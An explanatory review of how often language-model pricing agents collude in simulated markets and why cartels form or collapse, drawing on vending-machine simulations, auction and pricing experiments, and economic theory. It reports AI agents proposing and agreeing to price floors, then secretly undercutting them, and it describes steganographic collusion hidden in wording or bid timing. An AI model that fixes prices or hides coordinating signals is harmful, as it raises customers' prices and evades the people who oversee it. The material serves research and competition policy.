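# Collusion among language-model agents in markets: how often it occurs and why agreements fail to form or last

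## What counts as collusion, and how its frequency is counted

Collusion occurs when sellers who ought to compete keep prices high together, at their customers' expense. These sellers can be language-model agents, which are large language models that each act repeatedly in a market for one owner by setting prices, bidding or sending messages. Companies have begun to give such agents real commercial work. When several agents serve different owners in the same market, they may compete, drift into high prices without communicating, or explicitly agree to fix prices.

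A simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, produced a clear case of open price-fixing. In the simulation, which the press covered in July 2026, three agents based on the models Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 operated vending machines on the same street and could email one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. The Sol agent proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, arguing that everyone would then sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, but the Sol agent immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Inc. Russia adds that the Opus agent's water sales fell to zero overnight and that it also cut its price to $2.14 the next day.

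That exchange contains a proposal, an acceptance, a breach and a matching price cut, and not all of it is collusion. An explicit pact is an agreement in words between rivals on prices, output, customers or territory. Sol's floor was an offer until the others accepted it, and anyone counting pacts has to decide whether to include offers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) includes them. The researchers classified 2,583 emails from 20 earlier runs of the same simulation, Vending-Bench Arena. In one, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent invited a Gemini 3 Pro agent to charge $3.00 for water and $2.50 for other standard items. They label that email explicit collusion regardless of the reply, because each email is classified by what it proposes, not by what anyone does afterwards.

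In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other's conduct, without an agreement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in an online marketplace where each seller's agent has the single goal of raising its own margin. Over many price changes, each agent observes that rivals match price cuts, so a cut lowers everyone's margin, and that they often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, and the sellers' correspondence contains no evidence of collusion. The paper also describes an intermediate form, steganographic collusion, in which agents hide a signal in their choice of words or in the size and timing of their bids.

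Both definitions use a benchmark price. The competitive price is the one at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price in a single round (the one-round Nash equilibrium), and the monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whether or not collusion caused it. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports three cases in which AI agents bid above the competitive level. Prices alone would not have distinguished these cases. In two of them, both with low demand, the agents' behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion, though part of the markup remained when the researchers made the agents short-sighted. In the third, the agents did not punish a rival that undercut them, and the study attributes the high markup to market power created by the layout of the grid.

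The Opus agent was competing when it matched Sol at $2.14, and Li and colleagues never flag an agent for raising, cutting or matching a price on its own initiative. A single matched price is not evidence of tacit collusion either. Evidence would be a pattern in which prices stay high, other agents punish a price cut with a lower price or a refusal to trade, and prices then climb back.

Hints are harder to classify. Li and colleagues' codebook gives the example of an email in which an agent announces that it plans to raise its Coke price to $2.50 next week to improve margins. They call such a message "tacit collusion" if a reasonable competitor would change its retail prices after reading it, and they exclude vague complaints about costs. Economists normally reserve the term for conduct without communication. A hint may help agents coordinate silently, or it may start a negotiation that ends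 in an agreement, but a count of hints in emails measures something different from a count of markets with silently high prices, even though both are called tacit collusion.

### Why the law turns on agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits firms from agreeing to restrain trade, but lets each firm take account of what its rivals charge. King & Spalding's *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals* gives petrol stations at the same intersection as the classic example of such parallel conduct, since each owner can see the other's prices and could not sensibly be required to ignore them. Judge Richard Posner, in an opinion quoted in Winston & Strawn's *antitrust 101 tacit collusion*, held that "Collusion is illegal only when based on agreement", and distinguished forbidding rivals to agree from ordering them to compete. A plaintiff without direct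 proof of an agreement must therefore bring evidence that tends to exclude independent action. Tacit collusion is usually but not always lawful because, as Page points out in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, the Supreme Court permits mere interdependence but treats what it calls a "tacit agreement" as an offence. An explicit agreement is itself a violation, whether or not anyone carries it out. If three human shopkeepers had agreed on the $2.15 floor, the cut to $2.14 would not have been a defence. Li and colleagues use this rule to count collusion, but say that they do not mean it as a legal conclusion about software.

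*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law can be lenient towards tacit collusion only because it is difficult, unstable and prone to error among people, and that this assumption fails for AI agents. That claim has to be tested by measuring how often collusion among AI agents arises and how long it lasts.

### Four markets and one index

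Most of the measurements come from four kinds of artificial market.

In a Bertrand market, sellers set prices and buyers choose a seller. Competition pushes the price down to cost if the goods are identical, because the cheapest seller takes every customer. If the goods differ a little, a small undercut wins only some of the customers, and the competitive price stays above cost. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) uses a two-seller market of this kind, which Calvano and colleagues built in 2020 for simpler learning programs.

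In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. They collude by each producing less than the amount that would maximize its own profit, given what the others produce.

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Sellers can collude by keeping their asks high, and buyers by keeping their bids low.

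In repeated bargaining, one buyer and one seller negotiate a price over multiple rounds. They are not rivals, so their agreement on a price is an ordinary contract. Collusion occurs when a seller coordinates with other sellers, or when the two negotiators make a deal at the expense of someone absent, such as an owner.

A dollar of extra profit means something different in each of these settings, so researchers need a common scale. The profit-gain index supplies one:

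index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly. Suppose two sellers of water pay $1.50 a bottle, as in the Andon Labs case, and each sells 70 − 60p + 40r bottles a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The demand figures are invented. If both charge $2.00, each sells 30 bottles and earns $15.00. A seller that moves to $1.90 or $2.10 while its rival stays at $2.00 earns $14.40, so $2.00 is the competitive price. Joint profit is highest when both charge $2.50, where each sells 20 bottles and earns $20.00. If both keep to a floor of $2.15, each sells 27 bottles and earns $17.55, and the index is (17.55 − 15) ÷ (20 − 15) = 0.51.

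The floor is only 30% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but sellers earn half of the extra profit there because profit rises steeply at first and flattens towards the monopoly price. The same conduct can therefore look milder in a study that reports price increases than in one that reports the index. The index can also fall below zero. In a price war at $1.80, for example, each seller earns $10.20, which gives an index of −0.96. Because the index measures the degree of collusion rather than its frequency, an average of 0.5 over many runs (a run is one complete play of an experiment) may mean that every pair of sellers earned half of the extra profit, or that half the pairs earned the full monopoly profit and the other half competed.

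### Messages, agents, runs

The base rate of collusion is the share of messages, agents or runs in which collusion appears when nobody has told the agents to collude. The rate can depend heavily on which of these is counted. In a hypothetical experiment with 20 runs, each with four agents and 100 messages, suppose 2% of the messages in each run are collusive. Collusion then appears in 2% of messages but 100% of runs.

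| What the researcher counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that propose, hint at or accept a pact | 40 of 2,000 | 2% |
| Agents that send at least one such message | 32 of 80 | 40% |
| Runs with at least one such message | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Runs in which a rival accepts a proposal | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Runs in which prices then stay high to the end | 3 of 20 | 15% |

If collusive messages occur at random with probability p, a run of n messages contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 2% probability and 100 messages, that is 87%, or about 17 runs in 20. With 25 messages per run the figure would be 40%, and with 300 it would be above 99%, although the agents behave the same way. Experiments with many messages per run will find some collusion in nearly every run for this reason alone. Real collusive messages tend to cluster because one proposal draws replies, and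 clustering lowers the share of runs with any collusion. In the extreme case, all 40 collusive messages occur in a single run and the other 19 runs have none.

Li and colleagues found misconduct in 12.6% of emails, 74.7% of agents (59 of 79, counting each agent once per run) and all 20 runs. These rates differ as widely as those in the invented case. They cover every kind of misconduct, mostly false statements, and collusion is a small part of the total.

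The measured frequency also depends on which emails count as collusion. Li and colleagues treat an agreement to buy stock together as neutral, reasoning that a few vending machines cannot hurt a national wholesaler. If an email combines joint buying with a retail price floor, they classify it by the price floor, so it counts as collusion. But they count an email as a threat rather than collusion if it threatens a rival with specific harm unless the rival holds a price.

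Rare events are also easy to miscount. Li and colleagues had a language model do the first sorting and checked it against 50 emails that one of them had labelled by hand. Their reported accuracy implies that the model caught four of the seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. With those error rates, a classifier applied to the 2,000 invented messages would catch about 23 of the 40 collusive ones and wrongly flag about 46 innocent ones, so two thirds of the messages it flagged would be innocent. This calculation can't be used to correct reported rates, because one false alarm in 43 is too few to estimate an error rate reliably and the check covered all misconduct, not collusion in particular. But it does suggest that a reported rate of one or two per cent may be too high or too low.

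When agents cannot talk, there are no messages to count, so only the rate per run and the index can be used. The right count depends on the purpose. Someone who reviews flagged emails cares about the rate per message. A competition authority would want to know in how many markets rivals reach a pact, and customers are worse off only where prices stay high.

A collusion rate also applies only to the models tested and the date of the test. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of the games behind the $2.15 floor. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that three newer models did not collude in four games. Ten games is a small sample, and the opponents they faced may explain why the newer models did not collude.

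The experiments disagree about more than how to count collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents keep prices above the competitive level, and that differences between the agents generally weaken this effect. A sceptic could object that artificially simple markets produce the collusion seen in the laboratory. Whether collusion among language-model agents is rare may therefore depend on the conditions and on how it is counted.

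## Why rivals find it hard to agree and to keep an agreement

Sellers who would all profit from higher prices still have to settle on one arrangement out of many, such as charging a particular common price, dividing the customers, or taking turns being cheapest. Economists call this the coordination problem. Once the sellers have an arrangement, each can earn more for a while by undercutting it, and resisting that gain is the enforcement problem. The vending-machine agents in the Andon Labs simulation solved the coordination problem with a few emails, agreeing on a price floor of $2.15, but enforcement failed immediately. Talk helps mainly with coordination, because a promise that no court will uphold doesn't reduce the profit from breaking it.

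### When undercutting does not pay

The standard analysis of enforcement assumes an extreme punishment. All sellers charge the agreed price until one of them undercuts it, then charge the competitive price forever. Let C be a seller's profit per round while the agreement holds, N its profit per round under competition, and D its profit in a round when it deviates by undercutting rivals who are still charging the agreed price. The seller's discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's.

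A seller that keeps to the arrangement can look forward to C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A seller that deviates earns D once and N in every later round, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the arrangement is at least as profitable if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the gain from cheating for one round. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, the amount the cheater then loses in every later round.

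If the goods are identical, n sellers split the profit at the agreed price equally. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes nearly all of that profit, and if all of them compete, none makes a profit. Setting C = 1/n, D = 1 and N = 0 gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) uses this condition to predict that collusion is harder with more sellers.

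| Sellers | Each seller's share while colluding | Profit from one undercut, relative to colluding | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 times | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 times | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 5 times | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 8 times | 0.875 |

This condition does not depend on the agreed price, so when goods are identical, a modest price floor is no easier to enforce than the full monopoly price. The three vending agents were probably close to this case, since a one-cent cut wiped out the Opus agent's water sales overnight.

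When the goods differ, undercutting is less tempting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each of two sellers a cost of 1 per unit and a product of quality 2. Seller 1's share of the customers is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 0.25 governs how readily customers switch (a smaller number would make the products closer substitutes), and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Solving for the competitive price, the monopoly price and the most profitable undercut gives these values:

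| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of customers | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.223 |
| Monopoly pricing | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.337 |
| Best undercut | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62.2% | 0.412 |

The threshold discount factor is (0.4117 − 0.3375) ÷ (0.4117 − 0.2229), or 0.39. It is lower than the 0.50 for two sellers of identical goods because a seller that cheats has to cut its price a long way to win customers who prefer the other product, and earns only 22% more than it would by colluding. A lower agreed price is easier to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, they collect 71% of the extra profit that monopoly would bring and need a discount factor of only 0.17. The punishment does not have to be permanent. A single round of competitive pricing, followed by a return to the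 monopoly price, deters any seller with a discount factor of at least 0.65.

Ordinary commercial impatience is far too weak to prevent collusion in such a market. A firm that changes its prices daily and discounts the future at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round, and even with yearly price changes the factor would be 0.91. A language-model agent could be much less patient than its owner, since an agent told to maximise today's profit effectively has a discount factor of zero. But if collusion is rare even among agents that take later rounds into account, impatience can't be the reason.

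### Last rounds, hidden cuts and unequal sellers

The calculation so far assumes that the game has no known end, that everyone sees a price cut immediately, and that the sellers are alike. Relaxing any of these assumptions makes collusion harder.

If sellers know that they will play exactly 20 rounds, everyone undercuts in round 20 because nobody can punish them afterward. Since competition in round 20 is certain, it can't serve as a punishment for cheating in round 19, so everyone undercuts then too, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. If the one-round game has a single equilibrium, perfectly rational sellers therefore never collude, however patient they are. Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. Fonseca and Normann guaranteed their players 20 rounds and continued after each later one with probability 5/6. That probability acts as a discount factor, because a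 future profit that may never arrive is worth less.

A price cut is more profitable the later rivals discover it. If a cheat enjoys the deviation profit for k rounds before the others respond, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). In the Calvano duopoly, the required discount factor rises from 0.39 to 0.83 with a delay of five rounds and to 0.97 with a delay of 30. Secret discounts can therefore stop even fairly patient sellers from colluding. In Green and Porter's 1984 model, a seller cannot tell a rival's secret cut from a fall in demand, so the sellers have to punish both to deter cheating. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues adapted that market for simple learning programs in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* and found that the programs could still learn to collude, given enough time. Both low demand and deviations set off price wars, which were harsh at first and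 then faded.

When sellers are unequal, the condition must hold for each of them separately. In a market for identical goods, a seller with a share s of the collusive profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s. With an equal split between two sellers, both need 0.50. With a 70/30 split, the smaller seller needs 0.70 because it has less to lose from a price war and more to gain from undercutting. Unequal patience has a similar effect, because the least patient seller determines whether the arrangement survives. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* models both unequal patience and unequal access to data, where a seller that cannot reliably detect cheating cannot credibly threaten to punish it. The direction of these effects is more reliable than any exact threshold. In the paper, for example, sellers can choose only between the collusive price and the competitive one. That restriction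 alone would lower the threshold in the Calvano duopoly from 0.39 to 0.21, because cutting all the way to the competitive price earns a seller less than the best undercut would.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The general result behind these conditions is the folk theorem. Roughly, if a game has no known end and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Such an outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone.

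In a market, the outcomes possible under the folk theorem include the monopoly price, every price between it and the competitive one, turn-taking, many unequal splits, and competition in every round. The theorem shows that patient sellers can collude, but it doesn't show how likely they are to do so or how to choose among the arrangements. Two sellers who are both willing to keep to the monopoly price may keep competing simply because neither knows what the other expects.

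Talking should help rivals make that choice, although the theory doesn't show how much. Fonseca and Normann point out that the set of equilibria is often the same whether or not firms can talk, because courts won't enforce a secret price agreement. Communication is decisive in antitrust law but has almost no role in the standard model. Experiments with people are the best evidence on which is more accurate.

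### What people do when they can talk

Fonseca and Normann recruited 168 students at the University of Exeter to act as sellers of an identical good. In each round, 300 computerised customers bought from whoever was cheapest, paying up to 100, and production cost nothing. Six groups of each size (two, four, six or eight sellers) played 29 rounds without communicating, then another 24 in which they could chat by text for a minute before setting prices. The competitive price was practically zero and the monopoly price was 100, so the average selling price is also the profit-gain index in percent.

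| Sellers | Discount factor needed | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Average length of an agreement at 100 (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 |

The game's chance of continuing was 5/6, so collusion was an equilibrium for two, four and six sellers, whether or not they could talk. Without talk, groups of four and six competed away almost all the profit. Talking didn't change the incentive to cheat, but once sellers could talk, prices rose in all 24 groups, and in 14 of them every seller charged 100 in the first round of chat. This is strong evidence that coordination was the obstacle to collusion. Experience of the game doesn't explain the rise, because six other four-seller groups that never talked had average prices under 6 in both halves.

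With eight sellers, the model is wrong in the opposite direction. Their threshold of 0.875 is above 5/6, so self-interested players should have competed whether or not they talked, yet with talk the average price was 55. People evidently keep some agreements that they should break under the enforcement condition. Outcomes also varied widely, with eight-seller groups selling at 99 or 100 in 36% of the rounds with talk and at 1 or less in another 18%.

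Talking raised prices most with four sellers, by 75 points, compared with 43 for two and 54 for eight. Pairs could already earn a good deal without talking, while large groups found agreements hard to keep even after discussing them. If firms weigh the gain from talking against the risk of a fine, open cartels may be most common in markets with a moderate number of sellers. The number of cartels caught in markets with few or many sellers would then be a poor guide to how hard it is to collude in them.

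Agreements broke down more often in larger groups. After a round in which all sellers charged 100, the chance that they would not all do so again in the next round was about 5% with four sellers and about 22% with eight. Cheating often went unpunished. In 21 cases, someone dropped to 99 after a round in which everyone had charged 100, though two of these were agreed moves to turn-taking. In ten of the 21, the selling price was still at least 99 in the following round, usually after apologies and reproaches in the chat. In one eight-seller group, everyone charged 100 for twelve rounds before one player cut to 99. Another warned, "if you do it again - its heading for 1's", but several more rounds of cheating followed before anyone carried out the threat. By then the punishment had little effect, and prices averaged 38 for the rest of the game.

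So talk also helped enforce agreements by letting players settle a dispute without a price war, though the same leniency may have encouraged the cheats in that group. Talk also kept prices higher after it ended. When Fonseca and Normann reversed the order for four-seller groups, so that they talked in the first half and not in the second, the average price in the silent half was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Prices may therefore stay high after a competition authority breaks up a cartel, even without further communication.

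Auctions isolate the enforcement problem more clearly, because a bidder who promises to stay out gets nothing for it. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv (2017) paired students at the University of California, Irvine, with a new partner in each round, so nobody could count on punishing a cheat later. Each bidder knew how much the object was worth to them, which was between 0 and 100 points. The researchers counted an auction as collusive if the winner paid 2 points or less.

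| What the bidders could do | Collusive auctions, winner pays own bid | Collusive auctions, winner pays the other's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Bid only | under 2% | under 2% |
| Chat first | under 14% | under 23% |
| Chat first and send money afterwards | 71% | 79% |

Winners were free to keep all the money, as a purely selfish winner would have, but when the price was close to zero they gave away 44% of their surplus on average, most often exactly half. The prospect of a share gave the loser a reason to bid low and to be honest about the object's value. In a separate set of repeated auctions, pairs who could punish each other in later rounds colluded no more than these strangers did, even when they could chat. The comparison suggests that, for agents in markets, being able to pay a rival may matter as much as being able to write to one, at least where collusion requires one party to let another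 win.

Some auction rules also let colluding bidders punish a cheat during the auction itself. In an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, a ring of colluding bidders can appoint a winner who outbids anyone who breaks the agreement. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the appointed winner submits a low bid, and a cheat who bids slightly more wins the object before anyone can react. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2020), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, tested this with groups of three students who knew one another's valuations. Their instructions, which they could ignore, were that only the student with the highest valuation should bid. As the theory predicts, more of the rings held in the English auction, whether the groups stayed together or were reshuffled after every round.

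### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In Fonseca and Normann's markets without communication, people rarely coordinated unless there were only two of them. Simple learning programs can do better. Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices in the differentiated market described above using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes experiments with another, and corrects the estimate based on the profit it earns. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for one round, its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues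 found the same with unequal costs, different numbers of sellers and various kinds of uncertainty.

They interpret the pattern as collusion sustained by punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts this interpretation and proposes to prevent collusion by detecting and dismantling the punishments. Other researchers dispute it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which audits the punishments, describes work by Asker and colleagues that casts doubt on the interpretation for at least some high prices. The team studied programs that give no weight to the future, and found that prices fell to the competitive level once the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. The high prices in those cases came from gaps in what the programs had tried. A price that falls after a rival's cut and then recovers looks like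 a punishment, but it deters cheating only if the rival ends up worse off than before the cut.

High prices can also arise when firms cannot punish deviations because they ignore each other's prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses firms that repeatedly estimate demand from only their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that would maximise that round's estimated profit. If the firms begin by experimenting in similar price ranges on the same side of the competitive price, their prices can end up above it, in some cases at the monopoly level.

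The Q-learning result also has limits. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that standard learning algorithms often settle at the competitive price when goods are identical. And two programs that have each learned to collude with other partners may fail to collude with each other, because each has learned a different arrangement. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and further learning only partly restored it. They concluded that the coordination was "almost completely pair-specific".

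### When both sellers consult the same model

Language models may need far fewer rounds than Q-learning to reach collusive prices. Q-learning takes hundreds of thousands to millions of rounds, whereas agents built on GPT-4 came close within 100 in experiments by Fish and colleagues. Cao and Hu offer a theoretical explanation in which two competing sellers take their prices from the same model (*LLM Collusion*, 2026; revised in June 2026 as *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*).

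In each round the model recommends a high or a low price to each seller, and the sellers follow the advice. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, where r is a number between 1 and 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 2 + r and the other earns r. With r = 1.5, a seller whose rival charges the high price earns 3.5 with the low price and 3 with the high price. If the rival charges the low price, the seller earns 2 with the low price and 1.5 with the high price. So in a single round a seller does better with the low price, whatever its rival charges.

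The model's propensity, θ, is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round. Both sellers share that mode. The model's output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that a recommendation matches the mode. It is 1 if the output contains no randomness and 0.5 if it is all noise. After every batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. θ goes up if the sellers that received the high recommendation earned more on average than those that received the low one, and goes down otherwise.

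Take a model that starts at θ = 0.5, and let a be the probability that two sellers receive the same recommendation, which equals ρ² + (1 − ρ)². A seller that receives the high recommendation earns 2r with probability a and r otherwise, an average of r(1 + a). One that receives the low recommendation averages 2 + r − ra. The high recommendation therefore looks better if a exceeds 1/r. For r = 1.5 the two sellers must receive the same advice more than two thirds of the time, which requires a fidelity above 0.789. Cao and Hu's general formula for the threshold is

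ρ > ½ × [1 + √((2 − r)/r)].

The ratio under the root is the same as the enforcement threshold for this game, since (D − C)/(D − N) is (2 + r − 2r)/(2 + r − 2), or (2 − r)/r. At r = 1.5 it is one third. Sellers who relied on permanent punishment would need a discount factor of at least one third. Here a correlation of one third between the two recommendations replaces that requirement, so sellers don't need to be patient or threaten each other. Prices stay high because of a statistical mistake in the retraining. High recommendations look profitable because the rival usually received one too, although a seller that ignored the advice and charged less would have earned more.

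Below the fidelity threshold, the model always comes to recommend low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on the starting propensity. At a fidelity of 0.85, a propensity that starts below 0.154 falls to zero, and one that starts higher settles at 0.846 if the batches are large enough for chance to average out. Both sellers then charge the high price in 61% of rounds and different prices in 26%, so an investigator who looks for perfectly matched prices might miss the pattern. With small batches, chance can lead the model to recommend low prices instead. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, all starting at a propensity of 0.5. Collusion developed in 15% of runs with one round per batch, 70% with four, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64.

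Cao and Hu argue that companies raise fidelity when they remove randomness from a model's output to make its prices reproducible, and that infrequent retraining amounts to large batches. Sellers who override the advice or use different providers lower fidelity and make competition more likely. The theory's feedback loop is demanding, because a provider would have to collect prices and profits from rival sellers and train its model to favour whatever went with higher profit. The theory also assumes that sellers ask for advice without mentioning their own history, while a real agent normally has its past prices and sales in its context. They acknowledge that such context could lead the same model to advise two sellers differently.

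Shared advice can be dangerous even without that loop. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) finds in a separate theoretical model that customers are worse off the more closely firms' pricing algorithms are correlated. But similarity helps firms collude only when the arrangement has everyone do the same thing. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that agents with identical starting points can get stuck in games where each does best by doing the opposite of the other, and reports experiments with language models that fit the theory. Taking turns at the low price, or leaving an auction to one appointed bidder, requires agents to act differently from each other, so two copies of one model may hold a common price more easily than they run a bidding ring.

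## Pricing experiments in which agents cannot talk

An agent that cannot message its rival can still see the rival's prices, which is enough for tacit collusion. Several research teams have therefore tested language-model agents in markets without a chat channel. The agents cannot make explicit agreements in these markets, so the results cover only prices, output and profits.

The later experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market with agents built on GPT-4. In that market, each unit costs the seller $1.00, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92.

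### What an agent sees and writes

A run lasts 300 rounds. In each round, each agent receives a prompt with general instructions, the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of up to 100 past rounds. The record gives both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit. The prompt omits the demand formula and does not indicate that the rival is a program or that it is built on the same model.

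A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so each agent keeps two files, one for plans and one for insights. Every round, it reads both files, writes down its observations, rewrites the files and sets a price. The rival never sees the files, so the agents cannot use them to communicate. In a trial with a single seller, agents with both files settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased the files after every round.

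Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 after testing five models as the only seller in a market, with three runs each. GPT-4 settled near the most profitable price in all three runs, and none of the other models did in any run. Claude 2.1 refused to continue within the first six rounds in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might manipulate prices. This test matters because a model that cannot price well alone might charge too much simply by mistake when it has competitors.

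### A few phrases in the prompt

The main experiment compared two prompts. Both told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The first, called the profit prompt here, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

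Fish and colleagues measured prices over the last 50 rounds of each run. The index values below are calculated from the average profits they report.

| Model and prompt | Data collected | Runs | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | Dec 2023 – Jan 2024 | 21 | Well above the next row, sometimes above $1.92 | Close to 1 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | Dec 2023 – Jan 2024 | 21 | $1.69 | 0.55 |
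| GPT-4, undercutting prompt plus a preference for early profit | Mar – Apr 2025 | 12 | $1.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | Feb 2026 | 21 | $1.79 | 0.43 |

Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, and sellers given the profit prompt earned close to monopoly profit. The extra information about demand doesn't explain the difference, because fresh agents with either prompt answered yes in 20 cases out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more.

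Prompt wording also affected the results of auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have left them with no profit. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. Each average comes from 12 runs in March 2024.

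Fish and colleagues also matched an agent with the profit prompt against one with the undercutting prompt, again in 21 runs. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. A seller with the undercutting prompt could therefore exploit one with the profit prompt, even though two sellers earned the highest joint profit when both had the profit prompt.

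Sellers would have learned little about this risk by asking the model. When asked in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, GPT-4 answered that it would not.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results may not describe current models. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, still charged well above the competitive price with the profit prompt, but it earned less than half of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. GPT-4 had earned nearly all of it. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers also changed how the agents receive instructions and store notes.

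GPT-5.2's results also varied widely between runs. If both sellers had charged $1.79 in every round, the index would have been 0.89, about twice the actual figure. The median price, $1.72, is below the average, but the median profit is above the average and corresponds to an index of 0.60. A few runs with prices far above the monopoly level would produce this pattern, because such prices raise the average price but lower the average profit. Part of the high average price is therefore probably mispricing, which harms customers as much as collusion does but doesn't help the sellers.

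### Signs of concern about price wars

An agent could keep its price high because it expects its rival to retaliate against a cut. Fish and colleagues first looked for this expectation in the agents' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's written plans may not affect what it does next, so the researchers tested whether they did in this experiment. They went back to rounds 2 to 13 of each of the 42 runs, replaced one agent's plans with one of three sentences warning against price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged $0.039 higher than the originals. The effect was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt ($0.058) than for those with the profit prompt ($0.020),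 which suggests that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid cuts. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by $0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both tests, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that the plans influence prices, but the influence is small, since $0.039 is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The trials also covered only the opening rounds, while the high prices in the table come from the end of the runs.

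Fish and colleagues then estimated how agents responded to each other's prices after round 100. With the profit prompt, an agent cut its price by about 1 cent in the round after its rival cut by 10 cents, and about half of any change in its own price carried over into the next round. With the undercutting prompt, an agent responded to a 10-cent cut by lowering its price about a fifth of a cent, an estimate only weakly distinguishable from zero. The researchers describe these responses as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is stronger under the profit prompt.

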